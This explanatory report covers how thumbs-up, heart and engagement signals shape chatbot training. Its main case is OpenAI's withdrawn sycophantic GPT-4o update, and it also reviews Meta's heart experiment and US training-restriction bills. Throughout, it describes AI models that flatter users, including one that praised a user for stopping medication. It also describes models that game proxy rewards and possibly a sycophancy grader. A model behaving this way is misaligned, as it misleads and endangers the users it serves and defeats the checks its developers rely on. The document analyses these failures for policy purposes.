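# Restricting user-engagement and approval signals in language model training

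## How user signals reach a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from text to produce text. The companies that make them record which answers users mark with a thumbs-up, which of two drafts they prefer, how long they stay, and whether they return the next day. Some of this information affects how later versions of the models respond. A number of legislators, advocates and researchers want to limit this influence, and their proposals gained force after April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a noticeably flattering ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' ratings. Whether such limits would help depends on how user responses change a model, which can happen in more than one way.

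### Approval and engagement

A user signal is anything a company records from users that can help judge a model's answers. Most are either approval signals or engagement signals. An approval signal is an explicit verdict on an answer, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating, a heart emoji or a choice between two answers shown side by side. An engagement signal measures use rather than opinion, such as session length, messages sent, return visits or retention (whether a user is still active after a fixed period). A few signals fall between the two, such as pressing "retry", which gives no explicit verdict but suggests that the user didn't fully approve of the answer.

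Developers have trained on both kinds of signal for years. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes bots rewarded for the number of turns in a conversation, the length of the user's replies, or laughter, which the researchers detected by searching replies for strings like "ha" and "lol". The bots trained on laughter were extremely supportive and cheerful compared with the others. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a study on the Chai chatbot platform, the researchers built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would keep the last message without a retry. They judged the results by conversation length, retry rate and 30-day retention.

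Few users give approval signals, and they tend to give them at particular moments. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's work with the heart reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, which users gave to about 0.1% of messages. The hearts clustered in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them when saying goodbye. On Chai, very few messages received a one-star rating, so the star scale barely separated bad answers from middling ones. Ratings of any kind also record users' impressions, and someone who asks a question because she does not know the answer is poorly placed to judge the accuracy of the response.

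Engagement signals don't show why users behaved as they did. A long session may mean that the user enjoyed herself, or that she needed nine attempts to get a working spreadsheet formula. How much people use a system also doesn't reliably match their opinion of it. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a study of a conversational bot, found that ratings rose with the length of users' messages up to about 12 characters and then fell, though it warned that the ratings were noisy.

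Approval and engagement signals are nevertheless linked. Han and colleagues examined how users' reactions on their first day correlated with whether they were still active in the second week. A ten-point rise in the percentage of answers that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These correlations may not be causal, since people who like a product will both click hearts and return to it. But the link with retention was one of the reasons the team chose to train on hearts. An approval signal can therefore be used in training as a proxy for an engagement signal, which matters for any rule that forbids only engagement signals.

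### Post-training, step by step

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. At this stage it is knowledgeable but nearly useless as an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a raw model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied the name George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. A model that had been through post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's manner and conduct, answered in two sentences.

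Post-training usually starts with supervised examples, where the developer collects good answers to many prompts and trains the model to imitate them. At OpenAI, these answers come from people or existing models, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Imitation teaches the model the format of a helpful reply, but little about which of two decent replies is better.

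For that, developers gather judgments. Paid annotators compare pairs of answers under written guidelines, or users supply verdicts through the product. There are far too few judgments to score every answer the model will produce in training, so the developer uses them to build a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. With comparisons, the standard method (named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry) gives each answer a score r and fits the scores so that

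P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores imply that raters are equally likely to choose either response, and a one-point lead for response A implies that about 73% would choose it. Feedback on a single response can be modeled more simply. Han and colleagues took a million responses from live traffic, labeled each 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if not, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a heart. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of hearted responses in the set to 10%.

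The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In Meta's work, the model wrote four answers at a time and was trained on the best-scoring one, with a penalty that kept it from drifting too far from its starting point. The team ran on the order of 10,000 steps. No human reads the answers during this process. The reward model stands in for users, so its errors about them pass into the chatbot. Meta's heart predictor gave justified refusals low scores, because people seldom send a heart after a refusal, and it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Lambert treats this as a general feature of the method, because the reward is at best a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model optimized hard enough against a proxy will raise the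 score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

User signals are only one possible source of reward. In mathematics and programming, developers increasingly base rewards on whether the answer passes a check by a program, rather than on anyone's opinion of it.

### How one new term changes the winner

Developers want several qualities at once, so they combine several rewards. In the simplest form the total is a weighted sum,

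R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + w3·r3 + ...,

where each r is a score for one quality and each w is the importance the developer attaches to it. Suppose that a user describes a plan to leave her job and open a café, and that her figures do not add up. One answer points out the gap in the figures. Another tells her that the plan is inspired. The numbers below are invented, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and a third reward for the predicted chance of a thumbs-up.

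| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Predicted approval | R, approval weight 0 | R, approval weight 0.1 | R, approval weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Without the approval term, the candid answer scores 0.17 higher than the flattering one. It still scores higher when approval has a weight of 0.1, but at 0.3 the flattering answer scores higher, and training will push the model toward flattery. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.24, which is the original lead of 0.17 divided by the 0.7 difference in predicted approval. The weights and scores for helpfulness and safety stay the same, but those terms make up a smaller share of the total.

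The weights in the example come from Han and colleagues, who gave helpfulness 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions of a model with the heart reward at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Each reward scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the rewards traded off across the whole of training rather than within the score of one answer, as in the table. They then ran an A/B test, assigning users at random to the three versions. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3, while measured helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%.

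The larger gain raised the share of messages that received hearts only from 0.1% to 0.128%, but ordinary replies became noticeably more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Meta had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention, but users tend to give them at the end of a chat, so training on them made goodbyes more common. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the word appeared in every response. Both heart-trained versions also produced about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

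### The satisfied user and the well-served user

The flattering answer about the café is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Earlier definitions emphasize different parts of this, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several of them. In one, the model repeats back the user's preferred answer. In another, it favors responses that match the user's beliefs over true ones. The paper also includes Ajeya Cotra's 2021 description of people who will do anything to make you "short-term happy", regardless of what happens later.

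Researchers can define sycophantic agreement exactly when a question has a known answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines it as the model agreeing with a user's false claim, and includes only questions the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that errors from ignorance aren't counted. The paper treats agreement with a true claim as genuine agreement, and praise of the user as a separate behavior.

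Questions like the one about the café, or whether to cut off a brother, have no answer key. Replies to them have to be judged by whether they served the person, and agreement may well be the right reply. SycoDrift, a benchmark described in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the matter is, so that a grader can tell deserved from undeserved agreement.

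A thumbs-up does not show whether the user was well served or only satisfied. Users give it within seconds, but the consequences of advice appear weeks or months later, when there is no button for rating them. For many requests this hardly matters. A user whose code now runs is both satisfied and well served, and OpenAI is surely right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The difference matters when the user cannot check the answer or hopes to hear a particular one.

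### Where a user signal can act

The reward model is the best-known entry point for a user signal. There are at least four others.

1. Training data. Ratings can decide which past conversations become examples for imitation, and users' own messages can serve as the prompts on which the model practices.
2. The reward model. Users' clicks supply the labels, as with Meta's hearts.
3. Tests before launch. OpenAI tries candidate models on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so both approval and engagement count. A reward model can also do this work without any live users. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted heart score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that followed in A/B tests.
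4. The launch decision. Someone has to weigh the test results against other evidence, such as the misgivings of expert testers, and may give the users' verdict the last word.
5. Settings of the finished product. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and a company can rewrite it in an evening if users respond badly. Memory, which carries details from a user's earlier chats into new ones, adapts the chatbot to one person. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

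A rule may cover one of these points and miss the rest. If a training restriction (a rule on which data or objectives a company may use in training) barred thumbs ratings from reward models, the company could still train ten candidates on the judgments of paid annotators, show each to a sample of users, and release whichever earned the most thumbs-up. This is selection at deployment, where user signals are used to choose a model but not to train it. Han and colleagues recommend something similar. The versions in their ten-model comparison had not been directly optimized for hearts, and they propose using the heart score, alongside other checks, to block releases that would lower it. Conversely, a ban on A/B testing would still let the company use thumbs ratings in reward models.

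### What providers state about feedback in 2026

The major providers reserve the right to train on conversations, and they treat a rating as a separate permission. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells individual users that ChatGPT learns from their conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that Anthropic trains on consumer chats only with the user's permission, except for chats flagged for safety review. When a user gives a thumbs rating, however, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and may use it to study user behavior and train models.

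Defaults are stricter for business customers, whose data OpenAI does not use for training unless they opt in. The commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes the same default, except for conversations that someone has rated. Administrators of team and enterprise plans can switch off the rating buttons.

Google refers to usage more explicitly than either. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and accompanying guidance, last updated in August 2026, Google saves a user's chats, feedback and "product usage" if she leaves the "Keep Activity" setting on, and uses this activity to improve its services, including by training generative models. If she turns the setting off but submits feedback, Google still receives up to the last 24 hours of her chats. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training sources. *Facebook now uses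 AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) summarizes Facebook's December 2025 policy as also covering feedback given to the AI, and the company uses what it collects to personalize features, content and advertising. For Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personas, the tracking site ConductAtlas quotes a privacy policy that lets the company use personal information to measure its services and train its models.

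These are permissions, and a company may hold one for years without using it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs data as a reward before April 2025, and noted that it had been collecting the data for a couple of years. OpenAI and Anthropic also do not explain in these pages whether a given rating is used in a reward model, or how much weight it has. California now requires developers to publish a description of their training data, but on this point OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* refers only to information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their disclosures on the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

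## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

The most detailed public account of a user signal going wrong in training concerns an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. People who want to ban such signals cite the episode, as do people who want to keep them and use them better.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The April 25 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists better timing in saving memories, improved problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive in guiding conversations. It does not mention a new use of ratings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "intelligence and personality". He also conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for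 "flatters"), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Users complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes one who asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". When a Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication, it answered "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had been validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

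By Sunday OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. It rewrote the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the earlier version back first, and paying users got it on Tuesday. The new prompt was a stopgap. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later explained that system prompts have less effect on a model's output than post-training does.

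### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on April 29, according to VentureBeat (2025). In the post, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In its second post, on May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One was an additional reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

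This resembles the café example, but OpenAI published neither the weights nor a description of the primary reward signal. It also attributed the weakening to the changes "in aggregate", not to the ratings alone, and did not explain how memory or fresher data could weaken a reward.

OpenAI's two posts are hard to reconcile on whether training on ratings was new. In the first, OpenAI described using thumbs ratings to teach its models how to apply its principles, as if this were routine. In the second, it wrote that the April update introduced the reward signal based on these ratings. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used ratings in another way, such as to select training examples, but it doesn't say so in either post.

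### How the update passed review

OpenAI puts a candidate model through several checks before launch. It runs offline evaluations, which score the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, and safety evaluations, which at the time mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talk to the model at length, in what the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, a small number of users try it in an A/B test.

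The April candidate did well in offline evaluations and A/B tests, but some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers' work on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the launch process. The company therefore had to weigh the favorable results against the concerns of a few testers. It launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

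Hill and Valentino-DeVries added to this account in a November 2025 New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes, and OpenAI narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version known internally as HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI's post refers only to "usage patterns".

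If the employees are right, OpenAI trained the April model partly on an approval signal, then chose to deploy it partly because of approval and engagement signals. Neither account includes a claim that OpenAI trained the model on return visits. The reporters also don't give the size of the difference in return visits, which could have been small.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers saw the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said that HH had felt off, and the reporters describe it as too eager to keep the conversation going. OpenAI's statement may be literally accurate, since the team could have discussed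 sycophancy on Slack without anyone flagging it in a test report. But the employees' account makes the launch look more like a decision to trust the metrics than an oversight.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI made about a dozen promises in the two posts. It said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction gets heavy weight, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs ratings.

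This promise is the most relevant to a training restriction, but outsiders can say very little about it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI reported that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not say how. It also said that it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for, and that it tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. But according to the employees, they are also one of the measures on which HH did best, so moving weight from ratings to return visits would not obviously have stopped HH.

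OpenAI also continued to train part of ChatGPT on user signals. GPT-5, released in August 2025, came with a router that decides which model should answer a request. According to the system card, OpenAI trains the router continuously on signals that include how often users switch models and which responses they prefer.

The promise to test for sycophancy is easier to check, and OpenAI kept it for GPT-5. During post-training, the company scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and it called the A/B results preliminary. The GPT-5 system card doesn't make clear whether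 the grader used in training also produced the test results. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to produce responses that this grader scores well.

By November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1, OpenAI had added mental health and emotional reliance to the standard evaluations it runs before deployment. It also made a smaller change to GPT-5, making it "warmer and friendlier" after users found it too formal. Internal tests of that change found no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

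More recent documents are less informative on this point. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, does not mention sycophancy. It describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, but OpenAI introduced the evaluation alongside security measures for a model with advanced hacking abilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does report a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, on which Astra did better than its predecessor.

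OpenAI also promised to treat personality and other behavioral problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. Outsiders would struggle to confirm that it does so, since a model that never launches gets no release note. The closest case in the release notes is another withdrawal after launch. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of a different model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

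OpenAI has partly kept its promise to communicate better. Its release notes now cover small changes, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…". OpenAI also said it would explain known limitations when announcing updates. It did so for a voice update in June 2025, but the entries for model updates from January to May 2026 list none. Users can now choose among several personalities, as promised, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September 2025 partly in response to public input. The notes do not mention the opt-in "alpha" test phase that OpenAI said it planned to use in some cases.

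### What the case proves

The best-supported lesson is that the A/B test could not measure whether an answer served users or merely pleased them. Users in the test preferred a model that the company withdrew days later for being sycophantic. This lesson holds whatever made the model sycophantic.

The typical user may have continued to like the update, as the testers had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated it, but vocal users are not a random sample, so their reaction doesn't show that most users came to dislike it. If the typical user still liked the update, the failure would be more serious, because more A/B testing of the same kind would have produced the same favorable result.

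The case is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI made several changes together and called its explanation an "early assessment". To isolate the effect of the ratings, it would have had to train the same update with and without them, as Meta did with hearts. Neither post reports such a comparison. According to the Times, whose account is more definite, OpenAI's teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But this finding also comes from inside the company, and the reporters do not describe the analysis behind it.

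Accounts differ on which model OpenAI restored. According to the Times, it was a version from late March, known internally as GG. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, instead names a version from November 2024. The Times account fits better with OpenAI's release notes, in which the company wrote that it had reverted "the most recent update" and dated the previous one March 27. GG was also one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic.

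If the thumbs reward was new in April, something else had made GG sycophantic, and removing the reward would not have removed that cause. If OpenAI had already been using ratings in some form, they may have contributed to GG's behavior too, and the April update increased their influence. The public record supports either reading.

For the same reason, the April update cannot explain most of the harm that people associate with ChatGPT's flattery in 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. They report that such conversations took place throughout the spring and summer, but HH was in general use for only a few days. The cases are evidence about how GPT-4o behaved over a longer period, but they are weak evidence about what the thumbs reward added in April.

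### Why opposing camps cite it

Opponents of training on user signals can point out that OpenAI, a leading developer, added one to its rewards, saw no problem in its main metrics, and released the result to hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, and that the update weakened another reward that had been restraining sycophancy. Opponents can argue that safety therefore depended on a balance between rewards that the company couldn't measure. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix, and that addressing it fully would take substantial changes to how developers train their models.

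Those who would correct the signal rather than restrict it cite the same facts. OpenAI still called the thumbs signal "often useful", and it blamed the mix of changes and the lack of a sycophancy test, both of which a developer can fix. User feedback was also among the things OpenAI was monitoring when it recognized the problem over the weekend. The company later reported large reductions in sycophancy after it began to penalize it directly. But OpenAI has not disclosed whether it still used the thumbs reward when it trained GPT-5, so the improvement is consistent with either correcting the signal or restricting it.

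Neither a ban on thumbs ratings in the reward nor a correction confined to the weights would have stopped OpenAI from choosing which model to launch by user preference and return visits. OpenAI may have better evidence about the ratings' effect than it has published, since its engineers built many versions of the April update with different recipes. If some of those versions lacked the thumbs reward, comparing their sycophancy scores with the others' would largely settle what the ratings did.

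## The case for keeping user signals out of training

Some critics of user signals want the law to limit what developers may train on or what they may train a model to do. They argue from how training works and from what a company gains from a user's attachment. But the bills closest to this view are mainly privacy bills, and they would still let developers train on the approval of many adult users.

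### Why restrict training rather than replies

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Rewarding answers that users like changes the weights in whatever way raises the reward, which can affect conversations of every kind. For example, when Meta trained a chatbot to get more heart reactions from users, the chatbot also kept saying goodbye.

A conduct rule, which governs what a chatbot may say regardless of how a company trained it, works poorly for changes like these. A regulator can recognize a reply that encourages suicide, but will find it much harder to fault one that is slightly too encouraging. Suppose one model gives candid answers to 80% of people with weak business plans, and its successor to only 60%. Each of the extra encouraging replies might pass for a kind adviser's opinion. The change is visible only when the two models are compared,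 and each user sees one reply from one of them.

Repairs to a finished model are also unreliable. A new system prompt was only a stopgap for the problem with OpenAI's April 2025 update. The company had missed that problem before launch, even with access to the training data and weights, and a regulator who saw only the outputs would have less evidence.

Training can also produce ways of holding a user's attention that nobody designed. An employee who wanted a chatbot to discourage people from leaving would have to propose it, and a colleague might object. Reinforcement learning bypasses that check because it searches for high-scoring replies by trial and error, so a manipulative habit can emerge without anyone having described it. If the score depends on whether lonely users return, training will favor whatever brings them back. Removing the signal ends that search. This is probably the best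 argument for a ban, because it applies even to companies whose managers would be appalled by such habits.

The argument still needs evidence that ordinary user signals push models in this direction. Meta's experiment with hearts provides some, but it did not find emotional harm. The April update involved more serious behavior, but the ratings were only one possible cause.

### What a company gains from attachment

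Fifteen organizations made the commercial half of the case in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee on August 4, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, published it as *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), and the other signers included Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and Fairplay. The letter cited a Common Sense Media survey of children aged 9 to 17. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and a quarter of that group felt that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do. Among daily users, 42% expected to find it difficult to stop using it for a month.

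The groups argued that a ban on targeted advertising would "limit the business incentive to create addictive and emotionally manipulative chatbots". They did not make this argument about training. They objected to training on minors' data because, in their view, children should not have to surrender their "intimate conversations, emotions, and vulnerabilities" to improve a commercial product. This objection is to an unfair exchange, so it would hold even if the resulting model were perfectly candid.

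The incentive argument extends fairly easily to training. A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night may bring in subscription or advertising revenue. She also generates data, valuable partly because they show which replies kept her talking. A company barred from training on those data would have less reason to cultivate her attachment, though it would still have some, because an attached subscriber is less likely to cancel. How much a ban would weaken the incentive depends on how much of the value of attachment comes from the data, and the groups' letter gives no estimate of this.

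Supporters of a ban can also argue that developers would lose little by complying, because they could still base rewards on paid annotators' judgments and automatic checks. These substitutes make it hard to argue that a useful chatbot needs approval ratings in its reward. ChatGPT may even have become a mass-market product without a reward based on thumbs ratings, though OpenAI's account leaves this uncertain.

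### Whose data, which signal, which objective

A training restriction can limit whose data a company uses, which signals it uses, or what it optimizes a model for. Suppose a company wants to train its chatbot on return visits. If the law protects minors' data, the company must leave out the visits of users under 18 but may use everyone else's. If the law bars return visits as a signal, the company may not train on anyone's visits. If the law bars training a model to bring people back, the company may not do so even without user data, for example by paying annotators to mark the reply that would make them more likely to return.

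Legislators have mostly chosen to limit training data. In *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, a survey for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck and Fryc (2026) define "training restrictions" as limits on the kind of data providers can use for further training. They put "user engagement optimization" in a separate category, and their examples concern the product in use, such as a chatbot that urges people to stay, discourages breaks, or rewards long interactions. They do not mention in either definition what a developer rewards during training.

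Early state laws, such as California's SB 243, dealt mainly with disclosure and crisis protocols, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), while bills in 2026 frequently add limits on engagement optimization and rules on data. A bill can include both and still leave a gap between them, with one clause protecting certain people's data and another banning certain product features. The leading federal proposal follows this pattern.

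### The Youth AI Privacy Act

U.S. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced the *Youth AI Privacy Act*, S. 4199, on March 25, 2026. On August 5 the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the original text with a substitute from Markey and approved the bill by voice vote. Section 5(c) of the substitute bars a deployer, meaning anyone who makes a chatbot available to users, from processing a user's personal data "for the purpose of training a covered algorithm" if it knows that the user is a minor. The deployer also may not transfer the data to a third party for that purpose.

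Because the bill defines its terms broadly, section 5(c) appears to keep both approval and engagement signals out of training for users known to be minors, provided that the signals can be traced to them. Personal data cover any information linked or reasonably linkable to a person or device, including inferences about that person. A thumbs-up stored under a teenager's account would seem to qualify, as would a record of how often she returns, although the bill names neither. A "covered algorithm" is any computational process derived from machine learning or similar technology, which would include a reward model as well as the chatbot.

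A company can't avoid this rule by getting consent, even from a parent. The bill lets a parent extend how long a chatbot may draw on a child's earlier messages, but section 5(c) has no similar provision for training.

Section 5(c) has two exceptions, both for safety. A deployer may process a minor's data for the express purpose of testing for and identifying risks of harm to users, or of addressing risks it has identified. If a company found that its chatbot encouraged teenagers to skip meals, it could use those conversations to train the chatbot to stop. It could also study return visits for signs of dependence. The exceptions answer the objection that a complete ban would prevent companies from learning from children's conversations how they were harming them. They also make the permitted use depend on the company's purpose, and a company could use the same log of late-night sessions to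 reduce dependence or to increase it.

Section 5(d) also applies outside training. It bars deployers from processing what a known minor provides to the chatbot, except to generate replies to that user, within limits, and for the same two safety purposes. For instance, a company could not use teenagers' messages to decide which finished model to release, unless it was testing for harm. But the section covers only information that users provide to the chatbot. Companies observe session length themselves, so they may still be able to choose which model to deploy based on teenagers' engagement.

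Section 4(c) covers features that encourage compulsive use, and applies to developers as well as deployers. For a known minor, neither may configure a chatbot to include:

- rewards or incentives based on frequency of use, time spent or activity;
- notifications and push alerts, apart from required disclosures;
- badges based on use;
- unprompted messages or solicitations of engagement;
- signs that mimic human interaction, such as typing bubbles.

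The first item probably bans rewards offered to users, such as a prize for a teenager who chats every day for a week. Developers also use the word "reward" in reinforcement learning, where it could refer to an engagement signal, but Section 4(c) concerns features that a chatbot includes "with respect to such user", and the other items on the list are things a user would see. On this reading, a developer could comply fully while training on adults' session length.

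The bill's findings, which give the reasons for the legislation, support this reading. They attribute compulsive use to features such as notifications, unprompted replies and typing indicators. They cite "the potential for serious privacy violations" as the problem with training on user data. They do not state that such training makes chatbots more flattering or harder to leave. The bill thus restricts whose data companies may train on, and separately restricts product features, but it does not limit what companies may optimize a model for.

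Committee members appear to have given the training clause little public attention. In prepared remarks accompanying the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Ted Cruz, the chairman, described the bill as a ban on advertising and a limit on memory. The debate reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026) also concerned memory. Under the substitute, a session ends after 12 hours without a message from the minor or three days after it began, whichever comes first, and the chatbot may not use personal data from earlier sessions. Parents may lengthen these periods, up to an overall limit of 30 days. Markey opposed an amendment to remove the 30-day limit, warning that without it chatbots could keep a "permanent memory" of minors' disclosures.

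The committee adopted the substitute and four amendments from Senators Cruz, Budd and Lummis, so the version it approved differs from Markey's text. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the committee weakened or removed some provisions, including parents' right to sue, but still lists protection against training on minors' data among the bill's safeguards. As of late August, FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), showed no action after the committee vote, and neither the full Senate nor the House had passed the bill.

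### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The same coalition has a more ambitious model bill for state legislators. Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted the *People-First Chatbot Bill* for the Consumer Federation of America, EPIC and Fairplay, and published it in June 2026 with endorsements from dozens of organizations. It has no force until a legislature adopts it. Unlike the Senate bill, it would protect users of every age.

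The model bill bans providers from processing a user's chat logs or personal data for training if they know or should know the user is under 18. For adults, they must first obtain "affirmative consent". The request for consent must stand alone and describe the practice in plain language. The option to refuse must be at least as prominent as the option to agree and take no more steps. Accepting general terms of use or continuing to use the chatbot doesn't count as consent.

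This would reverse OpenAI's default of training on individual users' conversations unless they opt out. When a user presses thumbs-up, OpenAI can now train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out. Under the model bill, that click could hardly count as consent unless OpenAI also made a separate request for it.

The provider also may not punish a refusal by denying service, charging more or offering a worse product. Without this clause, a company could offer a discount to everyone who agreed to training, and the people with the least money would supply most of the signals. But the clause doesn't ensure that users make an informed decision. A user can understand that a company will train on her messages without knowing what thousands of similar decisions will do to the model.

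The model bill defines training as "the use of input data to adjust or modify a model", and input data as information that a user provides to a chatbot. It excludes testing for risks of harm, changes that address identified risks, and anything needed to comply with the law. As in the Senate bill, a company could therefore learn from conversations to make them safer. The definition of input data covers the contents of conversations more clearly than measures of user behavior, such as return visits and session length. A narrow reading might leave these measures out, because users don't provide them in any ordinary sense.

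Winters and colleagues give a reason for these limits beyond privacy. Their introduction describes restrictions on personal data as a way to reduce chatbots' ability to use "dangerous and manipulative companion-like features". The provisions that best fit this aim cover personalization rather than training. A provider may not infer a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities beyond what an express request requires. It also needs the user's consent and express request before it uses personal data from outside the chat to inform the chatbot's replies. These rules would make it harder to tailor a reply to one lonely person, but they would not stop a company from using data from consenting adults to train a model to be irresistible to lonely people in general.

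Section 4 deals with attachment more directly. It would require providers to assess their chatbots for emotional dependence and compulsive usage, and to publish information about the assessment at least quarterly. The bill defines compulsive usage as persistent, repetitive use that significantly impairs activities such as sleeping, eating or working. For minors, providers would have to disable any design feature or setting that creates an unreasonable risk of either problem, under rules written by the state's attorney general or a similar authority. The section would affect training objectives only if those rules counted an objective as a feature or setting.

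### Tennessee's felony proposal

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 1493* (2026) began as a very different kind of restriction, one that would have added new offenses to the state's criminal code. State Senator Becky Massey introduced it on December 18, 2025. PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony* counts eight prohibited practices, including knowingly training AI to "provide emotional support, including through open-ended conversations with a user" and training it to develop an emotional relationship with someone or act as a companion. Each would have been a Class A felony, which carries 15 to 60 years in prison, according to JD Supra's *AI Chatbot Regulation*.

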